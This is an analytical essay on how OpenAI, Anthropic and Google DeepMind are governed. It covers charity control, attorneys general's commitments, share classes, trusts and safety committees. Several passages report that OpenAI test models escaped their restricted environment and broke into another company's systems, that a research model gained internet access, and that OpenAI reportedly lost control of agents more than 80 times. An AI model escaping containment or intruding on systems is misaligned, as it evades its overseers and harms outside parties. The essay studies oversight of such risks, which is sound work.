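Nadella testified that Microsoft had been trying to protect a working organisation, and he called the directors' handling of the dismissal "amateur city". His account is plausible, because OpenAI's collapse would have hurt Microsoft's customers as well as its investment. He could have wanted OpenAI to survive without opposing the charity's mission, and an ordinary large customer might have wanted the same.

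Even so, Microsoft's offer weakened the charity's strongest power, which was to shut the company down. During the crisis, executives warned that OpenAI might collapse without Altman, and Toner replied that letting the company fail could be consistent with its mission. She was right under the original design, because a charity that thought its business was dangerous could close it and leave investors with nothing. But Microsoft had a licence to the technology, owned the computers and was ready to hire the staff. If the directors had let OpenAI fail, mostly the same people would have continued similar work at Microsoft, under a board with no duty to put humanity first.

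Toner and McCauley concluded in a 2024 article in *The Economist* that companies like OpenAI cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit when they govern themselves. Their experience supports the narrower point that a board can't defy funders and employees together. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if employees shared the directors' fears about a model, because the employees who signed the letter were defending a popular chief executive.

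### The 2025 restructuring and SoftBank's money

Part of the money in OpenAI's next large funding round depended on changing the charity's role. In spring 2025, SoftBank and other investors promised up to $40 billion, but SoftBank told its shareholders that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The $20 billion at risk was about one and a half times OpenAI's 2025 revenue. OpenAI finished restructuring in October, and the round closed at the end of the year at $41 billion, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026).

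OpenAI had proposed in December 2024 to end the charity's control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the charity would keep a minority stake and fund health care, education and science. But charities answer to state attorneys general, who protect the people a charity is meant to serve. In OpenAI's case, those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and financial adviser. She and Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI is based, pressed the company to change its plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the charity would stay in control.

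The final arrangement lies between the old structure and OpenAI's first proposal. This comparison follows Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that campaigned against the change:

| | 2019 to 2025 | OpenAI's proposal, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's control of the business | Full | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the directors and can block unsafe releases |
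| Priority when mission and profit conflict | Mission | Directors balance the two | Mission on safety and security; otherwise directors balance the two |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the charity | Not mentioned | No separate right |
| Promise to stop competing with a safer rival close to AGI, and help it | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, but not in the company's certificate of incorporation |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Yes |

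### What the attorneys general required

Jennings and Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for about 20 commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main ones.

The OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of shares that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell major assets or, with some exceptions, create new shares that can vote for directors.

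On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Suppose delaying a model by three months would cost OpenAI $5 billion. If the delay is due to a trademark dispute, directors can weigh that cost against the benefits of waiting. But if they are considering the delay because the model might help someone build a biological weapon, they have to ignore what it would cost shareholders.

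The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all of that board's meetings. The committee already had authority over releases before the restructuring, under a document from September 2024 that OpenAI has not published.

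The Foundation can also ask the company for staff, research and access to models free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The attorney general is entitled to 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control. A San Francisco court would settle any dispute over the agreement.

### Is it a real safeguard?

The best argument for OpenAI's arrangement is that two elected officials who own no shares can go to court to enforce it on the public's behalf. In an ordinary public benefit corporation, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the public, and they rarely have a reason to object when a company puts profit first. The rule on safety decisions is also stricter than the usual duty to balance interests, because directors cannot argue that a large profit justified a small danger. In *Attorney General Bonta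 Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General said he had "secured concessions" to ensure that safety came first.

The main weakness is that the Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. When the restructuring closed, only one Foundation director, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, did not also sit on the company's board. A director who helps set the company's revenue target must also be willing, on the Foundation's board, to replace anyone who pursues it too eagerly. The attorneys general required yearly training on these double duties, which may help honest directors notice a conflict but can't remove it. In LAist, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest" in the arrangement. More than 60 Californian non-profits had wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent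 organisation instead, as Blue Cross of California did when it became a for-profit company.

The Foundation's wealth gives it a conflict of interest of its own. At the end of 2025 it held OpenAI shares worth about $140 billion and rights to another $27 billion, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A delay that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would cost the Foundation about $1.4 billion, more than 30 times what it gave away in grants that year. It will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises tenfold within 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this could bias the committee towards speed. The ban on considering shareholders' interests should cover the Foundation's shares, but a director could still reason that more money for curing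 diseases is part of the mission.

Other shareholders keep some influence over the directors because they can remove up to a third of the company's board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote. If votes matched the ownership shares of October 2025 and the Foundation voted against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for it. Microsoft could therefore block a removal but could not carry one out alone. The Foundation would appoint the replacement, but directors might still hesitate to anger investors who could vote them out.

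OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security", so the public can't tell how far that right extends. It might not cover lobbying against a safety law, for example. Halting a release also doesn't address the danger from a model that OpenAI is still testing. The committee's power to oversee development may cover that case, but the agreement describes that power much more vaguely than the power to stop a release.

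### The committee's record

Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the first public account of how the committee works when he testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody at OpenAI had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted the testimony in a review that September and called it encouraging.

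This is evidence that a charity's committee can slow a company with billions of dollars of revenue at stake. But in the quoted testimony, Kolter does not say which models were delayed, why, or for how long. The lack of resistance would be more impressive if the committee had stopped a dangerous model for three months than if it had asked for an extra week of tests.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into another company's systems. The models had not been released, so the committee's best-known power was of no use. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. It has not made clear whether the committee knew about warning signs that OpenAI's staff had noticed weeks before the break-in without understanding how serious they were.

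Not For Private Gain argued that the incident was foreseeable, and that it casts doubt on whether OpenAI considered only the mission when it decided to keep testing. That goes somewhat further than the evidence, because engineers can misjudge a danger without anyone putting profit first, and the agreement binds directors, who may not have known about the tests. To judge whether OpenAI broke the rule, one would need to know what its directors heard and discussed. However, a committee that learns of such problems only afterwards provides little oversight, whatever the directors' motives.

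### What critics found in September

The same review checked OpenAI against all 20 commitments. Its results depend heavily on what OpenAI chooses to publish:

| Assessment by Not For Private Gain, September 2026 | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant, with little or no public evidence | 8 |
| Partly compliant or uncertain | 2 |
| Potentially non-compliant | 3 |
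| Not yet due | 2 |

The three potential points of failure were the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the Foundation's resources, and the independence of the company's directors. The reviewers found no sign that the Foundation had any staff to help it oversee the company. It had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to run its grants, and it still had no chief executive. The part-time directors on the Safety and Security Committee have other jobs and are supposed to oversee a company whose models can act faster than its engineers can follow.

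Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, did not dispel these worries at the trial. When a lawyer asked whether the charity employed safety researchers, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". It is reasonable for the company to do the research, but a committee that relies entirely on the company for information would struggle to notice the company's mistakes. The agreement lets the Foundation's board insist on more resources, so the Foundation's directors share the blame if the committee is short of staff.

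Six of the ten directors also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who had joined both boards in July, run banks that are OpenAI customers. Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. OpenAI's board decides for itself whether such ties compromise a director's independence.

The reviewers also found that OpenAI had let its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, go out of date. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year but had not updated it since April 2025, before the restructuring, so it did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model, Astra, was the first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, meaning that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human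 guidance. The framework did not yet specify safeguards for that level, so OpenAI had to work them out as it went along.

### A second independent director, but no annual report

The attorneys general gave OpenAI a year to find another director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) until 2021. He also joined the Safety and Security Committee and can attend the company's board meetings but not vote.

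In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He stressed that these were subjective guesses. If developers built superintelligence without better alignment methods, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, and "most people could die". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it tried.

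His statement matters for disclosure as well as oversight. OpenAI has told employees it expects to be a listed company in 2027 or sooner. Anyone who buys its shares will be investing in a company controlled by a charity, and a director of that charity has publicly put the risk of catastrophe within three years at roughly one in seven.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, gave OpenAI little credit for the appointment. It noted that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors are independent of the company's board, and suspected that OpenAI wanted good publicity after the July incident. Two directors can't outvote the other nine, but Christiano has the expertise to ask hard questions, and investors and the attorneys general would notice if he resigned in protest.

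OpenAI also promised that the company would report publicly on progress towards its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain had found no report by early September 2026, though a year had not yet passed, and none appears to have come out by early December. The Foundation's tax filing covers its finances, but the public still doesn't know which models the committee delayed, what it learned before the July incident or what help it has. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to answer those questions in its first report.

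### Pauses and new safety reviews

OpenAI changed its practices after the July incident. In August it paused some training and testing of its most capable models until it could move the work to more secure systems. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra in September. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

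In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described more lasting changes. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also reviews each model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before public release. These reviews partly close the gap the incident exposed, because a model can now face a formal review long before its release.

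On 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Outsiders could give the committee information that does not depend on OpenAI's managers.

Pausing expensive training is better evidence of commitment than a promise, because idle chips cost money and rivals keep working. But the September pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI could restart when it thought the problem was solved. It is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee ordered either pause or only heard about it. If managers made the decisions, they deserve credit for caution, but the pauses are weak evidence that the charity could have stopped managers who wanted to continue.

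On the day OpenAI announced its outside assessors, California Attorney General Bonta sued both the company and the OpenAI Foundation over the July incident, ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported. He accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), of creating what the law calls a "public nuisance". In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, broke its own policies and obstructed his investigation. He also says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

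No court has yet tested these claims. Bonta is suing under California's nuisance and unfair business practices laws, not under the agreement he made with OpenAI a year earlier, so the case may not settle whether OpenAI has kept its 20 commitments. But by naming the Foundation as a defendant, he treats the charity as responsible for the company's conduct, not merely as its largest charitable shareholder.

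### The verdict in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's lawsuit could have settled whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission with Microsoft's help. OpenAI denied that it had. It had already dismissed similar arguments in a letter to Bonta defending its restructuring, and said that it was meeting its legal obligations (OpenAI, 2025).

The jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the court dismissed his claims. A plaintiff must sue within a fixed period, which generally starts when they knew or should have known about the harm. OpenAI had announced its for-profit partnership and Microsoft's first investment in 2019, and Musk did not bring his federal case until August 2024.

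The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Microsoft had helped it do so. A private donor's missed deadline does not stop a state attorney general from enforcing a charity's duties. In the agreement that let the restructuring go ahead, Bonta relied on OpenAI's account of the facts and expressly reserved all his rights.

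## Trustees, founders and voteless investors at Anthropic

Anthropic, which has no charity above it, tries to protect its mission from investors by controlling who can vote. Outside investors own much of the company, but a group of trustees elects most of the directors, and the seven founders hold a majority of the votes on most other matters.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) divides the company's stock into five classes:

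| Class | Who holds it | Claim on the company's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share |
| N | Mainly strategic funders such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote, including the election of the other directors |
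| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

If another company bought Anthropic, the Class A and Class N shareholders would split the price, and the other three classes would get nothing.

Class A shareholders together have 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares Anthropic sells, so a proposal they all supported would fail if the founders' company opposed it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

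The founders can use their 50.1% as a block only if a majority of them agree. Otherwise, their company must split its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favoured a proposal, 60% of the founders' votes would also count in favour, and it would pass. The public therefore decides when the founders are deadlocked, and no single founder controls the company.

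Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. Lichtenberg calculated that a founder could give away 98% and still keep a say over the controlling vote. This could help safety, because a founder who owns less loses less money from a delay. A 1% fall in Anthropic's value would cost each founder about $200 million now, but about $40 million after the promised donations. Rijo found that Amodei also has some extra votes, because two charities that own shares have irrevocably given him the right to vote them.

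Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into its Public Benefit Fund. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, the fund could give to non-profits or support Anthropic's mission in other ways. Like OpenAI's old profit caps, the fund shares gains with the public only if AI succeeds.

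### The trust since 2023

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, a week before Amazon's first investment. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five trustees with no financial interest in the company's success, who would balance the public's interests with those of shareholders. The trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two and finally three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Each stage depended on time passing or on Anthropic raising enough money.

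The first five trustees were Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND; Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center; Kanika Bahl and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who led global health charities; and Zach Robinson, who led an organisation that supported effective altruism projects. Only Shah, now the chair, is still a trustee. Christiano left in 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government and has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

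Shah's current fellow trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Anthropic had praised Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's background in law and international affairs when he joined, but he was no longer a trustee by the time of the filing.

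Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The changes in its membership support him, since Christiano, a former trustee, is an alignment researcher and none of the four current trustees is known mainly for such work. Trustees choose directors and don't test models, so judgement and independence arguably matter more than technical knowledge. But trustees also need to know when directors have failed, and without a specialist among them they depend heavily on what Anthropic tells them about its models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a similar problem, although its members include two specialists.

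Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier says this could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

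### Electing a director

The trust now elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them. The founders' company normally chooses the other three. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that together they can choose the entire board. Neither the founders nor Amazon could use an ordinary shareholder vote to stop the trust from replacing a director it elected. The trust cannot remove the other three directors, but its four could outvote them.

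Investors had a little more influence before the listing:

| | Before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Elects four directors | Elects four directors |
| Founders | Ordinary votes, with no special class | 50.1% of the general vote, usually enough to elect three directors |
| Outside investors | Holders of preferred shares elect one director | No seat of their own |
| Employees | No special class | Votes on limited matters through Class E |

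According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, the preferred shareholders elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. She is a partner at Spark Capital, one of Anthropic's early investors. Ordinary shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes and that the founders' special share was meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. In September the company asked those shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Investors who agreed gave up influence, but the IPO would let them sell their shares on the stock market.

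The trust's majority has also been fragile in practice. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May 2026, about a month after the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. All four seats therefore seem to have been full for only a few weeks. The trust had not replaced Kreps by early October, which left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Amodei would have had the deciding vote if the board had split along those lines over whether to release a model.

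Stock exchange rules usually require independent directors to handle nominations. Anthropic is exempt because the trust can elect most of its board, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the committee that handles nominations and governance. The trust was designed to keep the board independent of investors, but it has also allowed a founder to sit on a committee from which she might otherwise be barred.

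### Changing the trust's powers

From the beginning, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic explained in 2023 that it allowed this because the trust was an experiment. The majority required would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic did not publish the figures.

Critics worried that this made the trust much weaker than it looked. In one scenario they discussed, an activist investor buys enough shares to reach the required majority, replaces Anthropic's managers with people who care more about profit, and sells once the share price has risen. Amazon's and Google's large stakes made it easier to imagine shareholders forming such a majority together. One critic suggested counting votes by the square root of each shareholder's holding, so that an investor with 100 times as many shares would have only ten times as many votes.

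Shortly before the listing, loops read Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and found that it gave shareholders no way to overrule the trust. Converting the trust's stock into ordinary shares required the trustees' consent. Any power to overrule them therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. loops asked Anthropic to publish it, and on 22 October the *Wall Street Journal* also complained about the secrecy. Four days later Anthropic published the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus.

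The main people who can now overrule the trust are the company's founders and employees, who Mowshowitz says can do so together. The founders have 50.1% of the general vote, and employees vote separately through Class E shares on certain protections in the company's structure. Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E shares, so a rival can't gain influence by hiring them.

This largely removes the old fear of an activist investor, who could not get a majority even by buying every share on the market while the founders' share exists. But it creates a different problem, because managers and employees acting together have a legal way to overrule the trust. A similar alliance defeated OpenAI's board in November 2023, although the board had a legal right to dismiss Altman. Many Anthropic employees own shares and would lose money if trustees insisted on a long delay. However, founders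 who wanted to weaken the trust for commercial reasons would have to persuade their employees, many of whom joined Anthropic because they were worried about AI. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, shows that some are willing to object publicly.

The seven founders' special share ends if the number of them at Anthropic stays below three for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after the founders' share ends. Public shareholders would then decide the elections that the founders now control, but only about a third of the board would come up for election each year because directors would serve overlapping three-year terms. An investor might need three annual meetings to win all three seats outside the trust's control, and would still have a minority of the board.

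Anthropic has planned for the trust losing its share, which the company says would "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Directors would still have to pursue the public benefit, KSL reported, but ordinary shareholders could choose the directors who decide what that requires.

### Delaying a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that would earn billions of dollars, and some of its safety researchers want to hold it back for six months. The managers would normally decide whether to do so. Amodei could order the delay himself, and Amazon, Google and public shareholders could not vote it down.

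If Amodei wanted to release the model anyway, the directors could overrule him, or dismiss him if he refused. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Frazier had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that managers leave such a decision to the board. OpenAI's safety committee has a written right to halt a release.

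Anthropic told investors that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI. The trustees can advise the company, and they can replace the four directors they elect with people who would order a delay in releasing a model. Replacing directors is a strong power, but it is slow to use. If the trustees heard on Monday about a danger in a model due for release on Friday, they would have four days to understand the evidence, find new directors and get them to act.

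The certificate that loops examined required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. That notice could give the trustees time to intervene before a buyer took a dangerous model. But selling access to a model through the cloud may not count as a transfer, so the rule may not cover an ordinary release.

The trustees may use their power best by choosing directors who would insist on hearing about safety problems early. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether they have done so. No public account describes the trust or its directors stopping a release, whereas Zico Kolter testified that OpenAI's committee had asked for two delays. Anthropic's managers may have been careful enough that nobody needed to intervene, or those with the power to intervene may have been unwilling to use it.

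### Is it good to shut investors out?

The argument for limiting investors' votes is that most investors bought shares to make money. In 2023, OpenAI's investors pressed for Altman's return within days of his dismissal. Anthropic's investors could apply the same pressure, but they could not elect directors who agreed with them. The prospectus describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders accepted that the danger was real before most of their funders had said anything about it.

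Such arrangements have become common for reasons unrelated to safety. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Investors have therefore done reasonably well without control. The figures don't measure whether founders with extra votes take more care to protect other people's lives.

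The main argument against founder control is that founders can be wrong or change their minds. Each has a fortune in Anthropic shares, even after the promised donations, and years of work to defend. They also believe the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, which makes it easy to justify one more release to stay there. Shareholders might want to replace a reckless founder simply to protect their money, but at Anthropic only the directors can do that. The trustees choose most of the directors, so if the trust is weak, little else can restrain the founders.

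Removing investors' votes also stops them from voting for more caution. A pension fund that owns a bit of every company has a financial reason to worry about catastrophe, but it has almost no say at Anthropic. Amazon could not vote for stricter safety tests even if its directors became convinced that the tests were necessary. A strategic funder can conveniently point to its lack of a vote when asked what it did about the danger, even though it agreed to hold non-voting shares.

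### Who can enforce the public benefit?

Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because the directors have a duty to balance profit against the public benefit. Investors went on to buy a record amount, though the duty may still have lowered the price.

The duty is hard to enforce. A shareholder needs $2 million of stock to sue, which was about 24,000 shares at the offering price. Any large fund could afford that, but winning might force the company to give up profit and so reduce the value of the fund's shares. People who own no shares can't sue, though they have the strongest reason to. The trust probably couldn't sue on its own under this rule either, since it owns one share with no claim on the company's value.

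A shareholder who did sue would struggle to win. Under Delaware law, directors have met their duty if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. A director could say that releasing a risky model would keep a careful company ahead of careless rivals, and many reasonable people in the industry believe that. A suit would be more likely to succeed if the board had never considered the public than if it had done so and chosen badly.

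The trustees also have a duty to the mission, but outsiders can't enforce it either. Under the trust's 2023 terms, only Anthropic and groups of shareholders who had owned enough stock for long enough could sue to enforce it. Anthropic was never a charity, so attorneys general don't have the power over its mission that two of them used over OpenAI's. They could still sue Anthropic under ordinary consumer protection or nuisance laws.

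### Can Anthropic afford to slow down?

No shareholder can force Anthropic to put profit first, and it has enough money to delay a model release moderately. Its revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If holding back a model cut revenue by a quarter for six months, Anthropic would lose about $8.5 billion in revenue, or 7% of what it expected to keep from its November share sales.

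A pause of several years would be very different because Anthropic needs rapid growth to pay for the purchase commitments and leases it has signed. These total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The founders' votes protect them from angry shareholders, but the company would still have to meet these commitments.

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk in response. This shows that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes turn away a powerful customer on principle. But letting competitors build a better model would be a much larger sacrifice than refusing two uses of an existing one.

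Mowshowitz read the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic will not "pace the frontier", or slow the development of the most capable models, on its own. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it thinks other measures would be useless unless the whole industry adopted them. He also thought Anthropic had understated its willingness to pay for safety, presumably to reassure investors. If so, its managers may be more cautious than the prospectus suggests, but investors who relied on it when buying shares could fairly complain about that caution.

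In November, Anthropic added a warning to its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy it first published in 2023, and meeting it would trigger extra safety rules. If AI speeds up AI research, a company that pauses for six months could fall much further behind than it would have a few years ago, and everyone would have less time to check whether new models are safe.

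### Proposals for a shared limit

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

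A shared limit needs a measurement that every developer accepts. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. If it improved to one in five, its perplexity would fall to 5. Lower scores mean better predictions, so developers could agree not to go below a certain score until they had the right safeguards. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as intelligence.

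Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its developer rewards successful attempts. A model can become much better at hacking or research this way without getting better at predicting ordinary text. A developer that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more dangerous without breaking the agreement.

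His objections are strong, but they apply to the measurement, not the idea of a limit. Developers could combine perplexity with tests of what models can do, or limit the computing power used in training, though each has its own loopholes. An agreement among competitors to hold back better products might also break competition law unless governments approved it.

The exchange still matters because Anthropic had told investors that a slowdown works only if the whole industry takes part, and its largest rival then offered to discuss such a slowdown. By early December the two companies had not agreed on a measure, let alone a limit. Any agreement would also have to include Google and xAI, which could otherwise overtake them both.

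## When the funder owns the developer: Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic's largest investors have no vote, and OpenAI's cannot appoint its directors. Google DeepMind and xAI, by contrast, each have a single corporate owner that both funds and controls them. Unless someone else can enforce that owner's safety promises, they depend on its willingness to keep them.

### What DeepMind's founders bargained for

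Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, knowing that AI could be dangerous. In a 2011 interview, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". He put the chance that humanity would die out within a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $400 million, as Tim Smith reported for the news site Sifted. The founders reportedly required that Google keep the technology out of military hands and that an ethics board oversee it. Facebook had reportedly offered more money but would not accept such a board.

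According to a 2019 profile of Hassabis in the magazine *1843*, summarised by 9to5Google, Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. The ethics board would have sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created", so on paper Google had given up control of what might be DeepMind's most valuable product.

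But a contract is effective only if someone is willing to enforce it in court. After the sale, DeepMind was a subsidiary that depended on Google for its budget, and its founders worked for Google. Unlike OpenAI's charity, which two attorneys general oversee, DeepMind had no outside enforcer.

### An ethics board that met once

Suleyman pushed hardest for the board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). The book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*.

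The board seems to have met only once. Walter Isaacson writes in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk that it met at SpaceX, and that the attendees included Musk, Hassabis, Google's co-founder Larry Page and the investor Reid Hoffman. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a critical 2026 blog post, quotes a timeline by the AI researcher Andreas Kirsch, who dates the meeting to 2015. He calls it "one informal meeting" and says the board was then "effectively abandoned".

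Musk and Hoffman helped fund OpenAI that same year. In May 2015, Sam Altman had written to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email later became public through Musk's lawsuit. Google had fair reason to object to board members who were financing a competitor, but it could have replaced them and kept the board.

Google treated other outside advisers much the same way. DeepMind's health business had a panel of independent reviewers, who published critical reports until Google absorbed the business and the panel closed. In 2019 Google announced an external council on AI ethics, then dissolved it just over a week later because employees objected to one of its members.

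### The end of the independence talks

DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure. One idea was to adopt a structure used by non-profits, because the founders believed a single company should not control such powerful AI. Parmy Olson, who first reported the story in *The Wall Street Journal*, later described a plan for a "global interest company" in her book *Supremacy* (2024).

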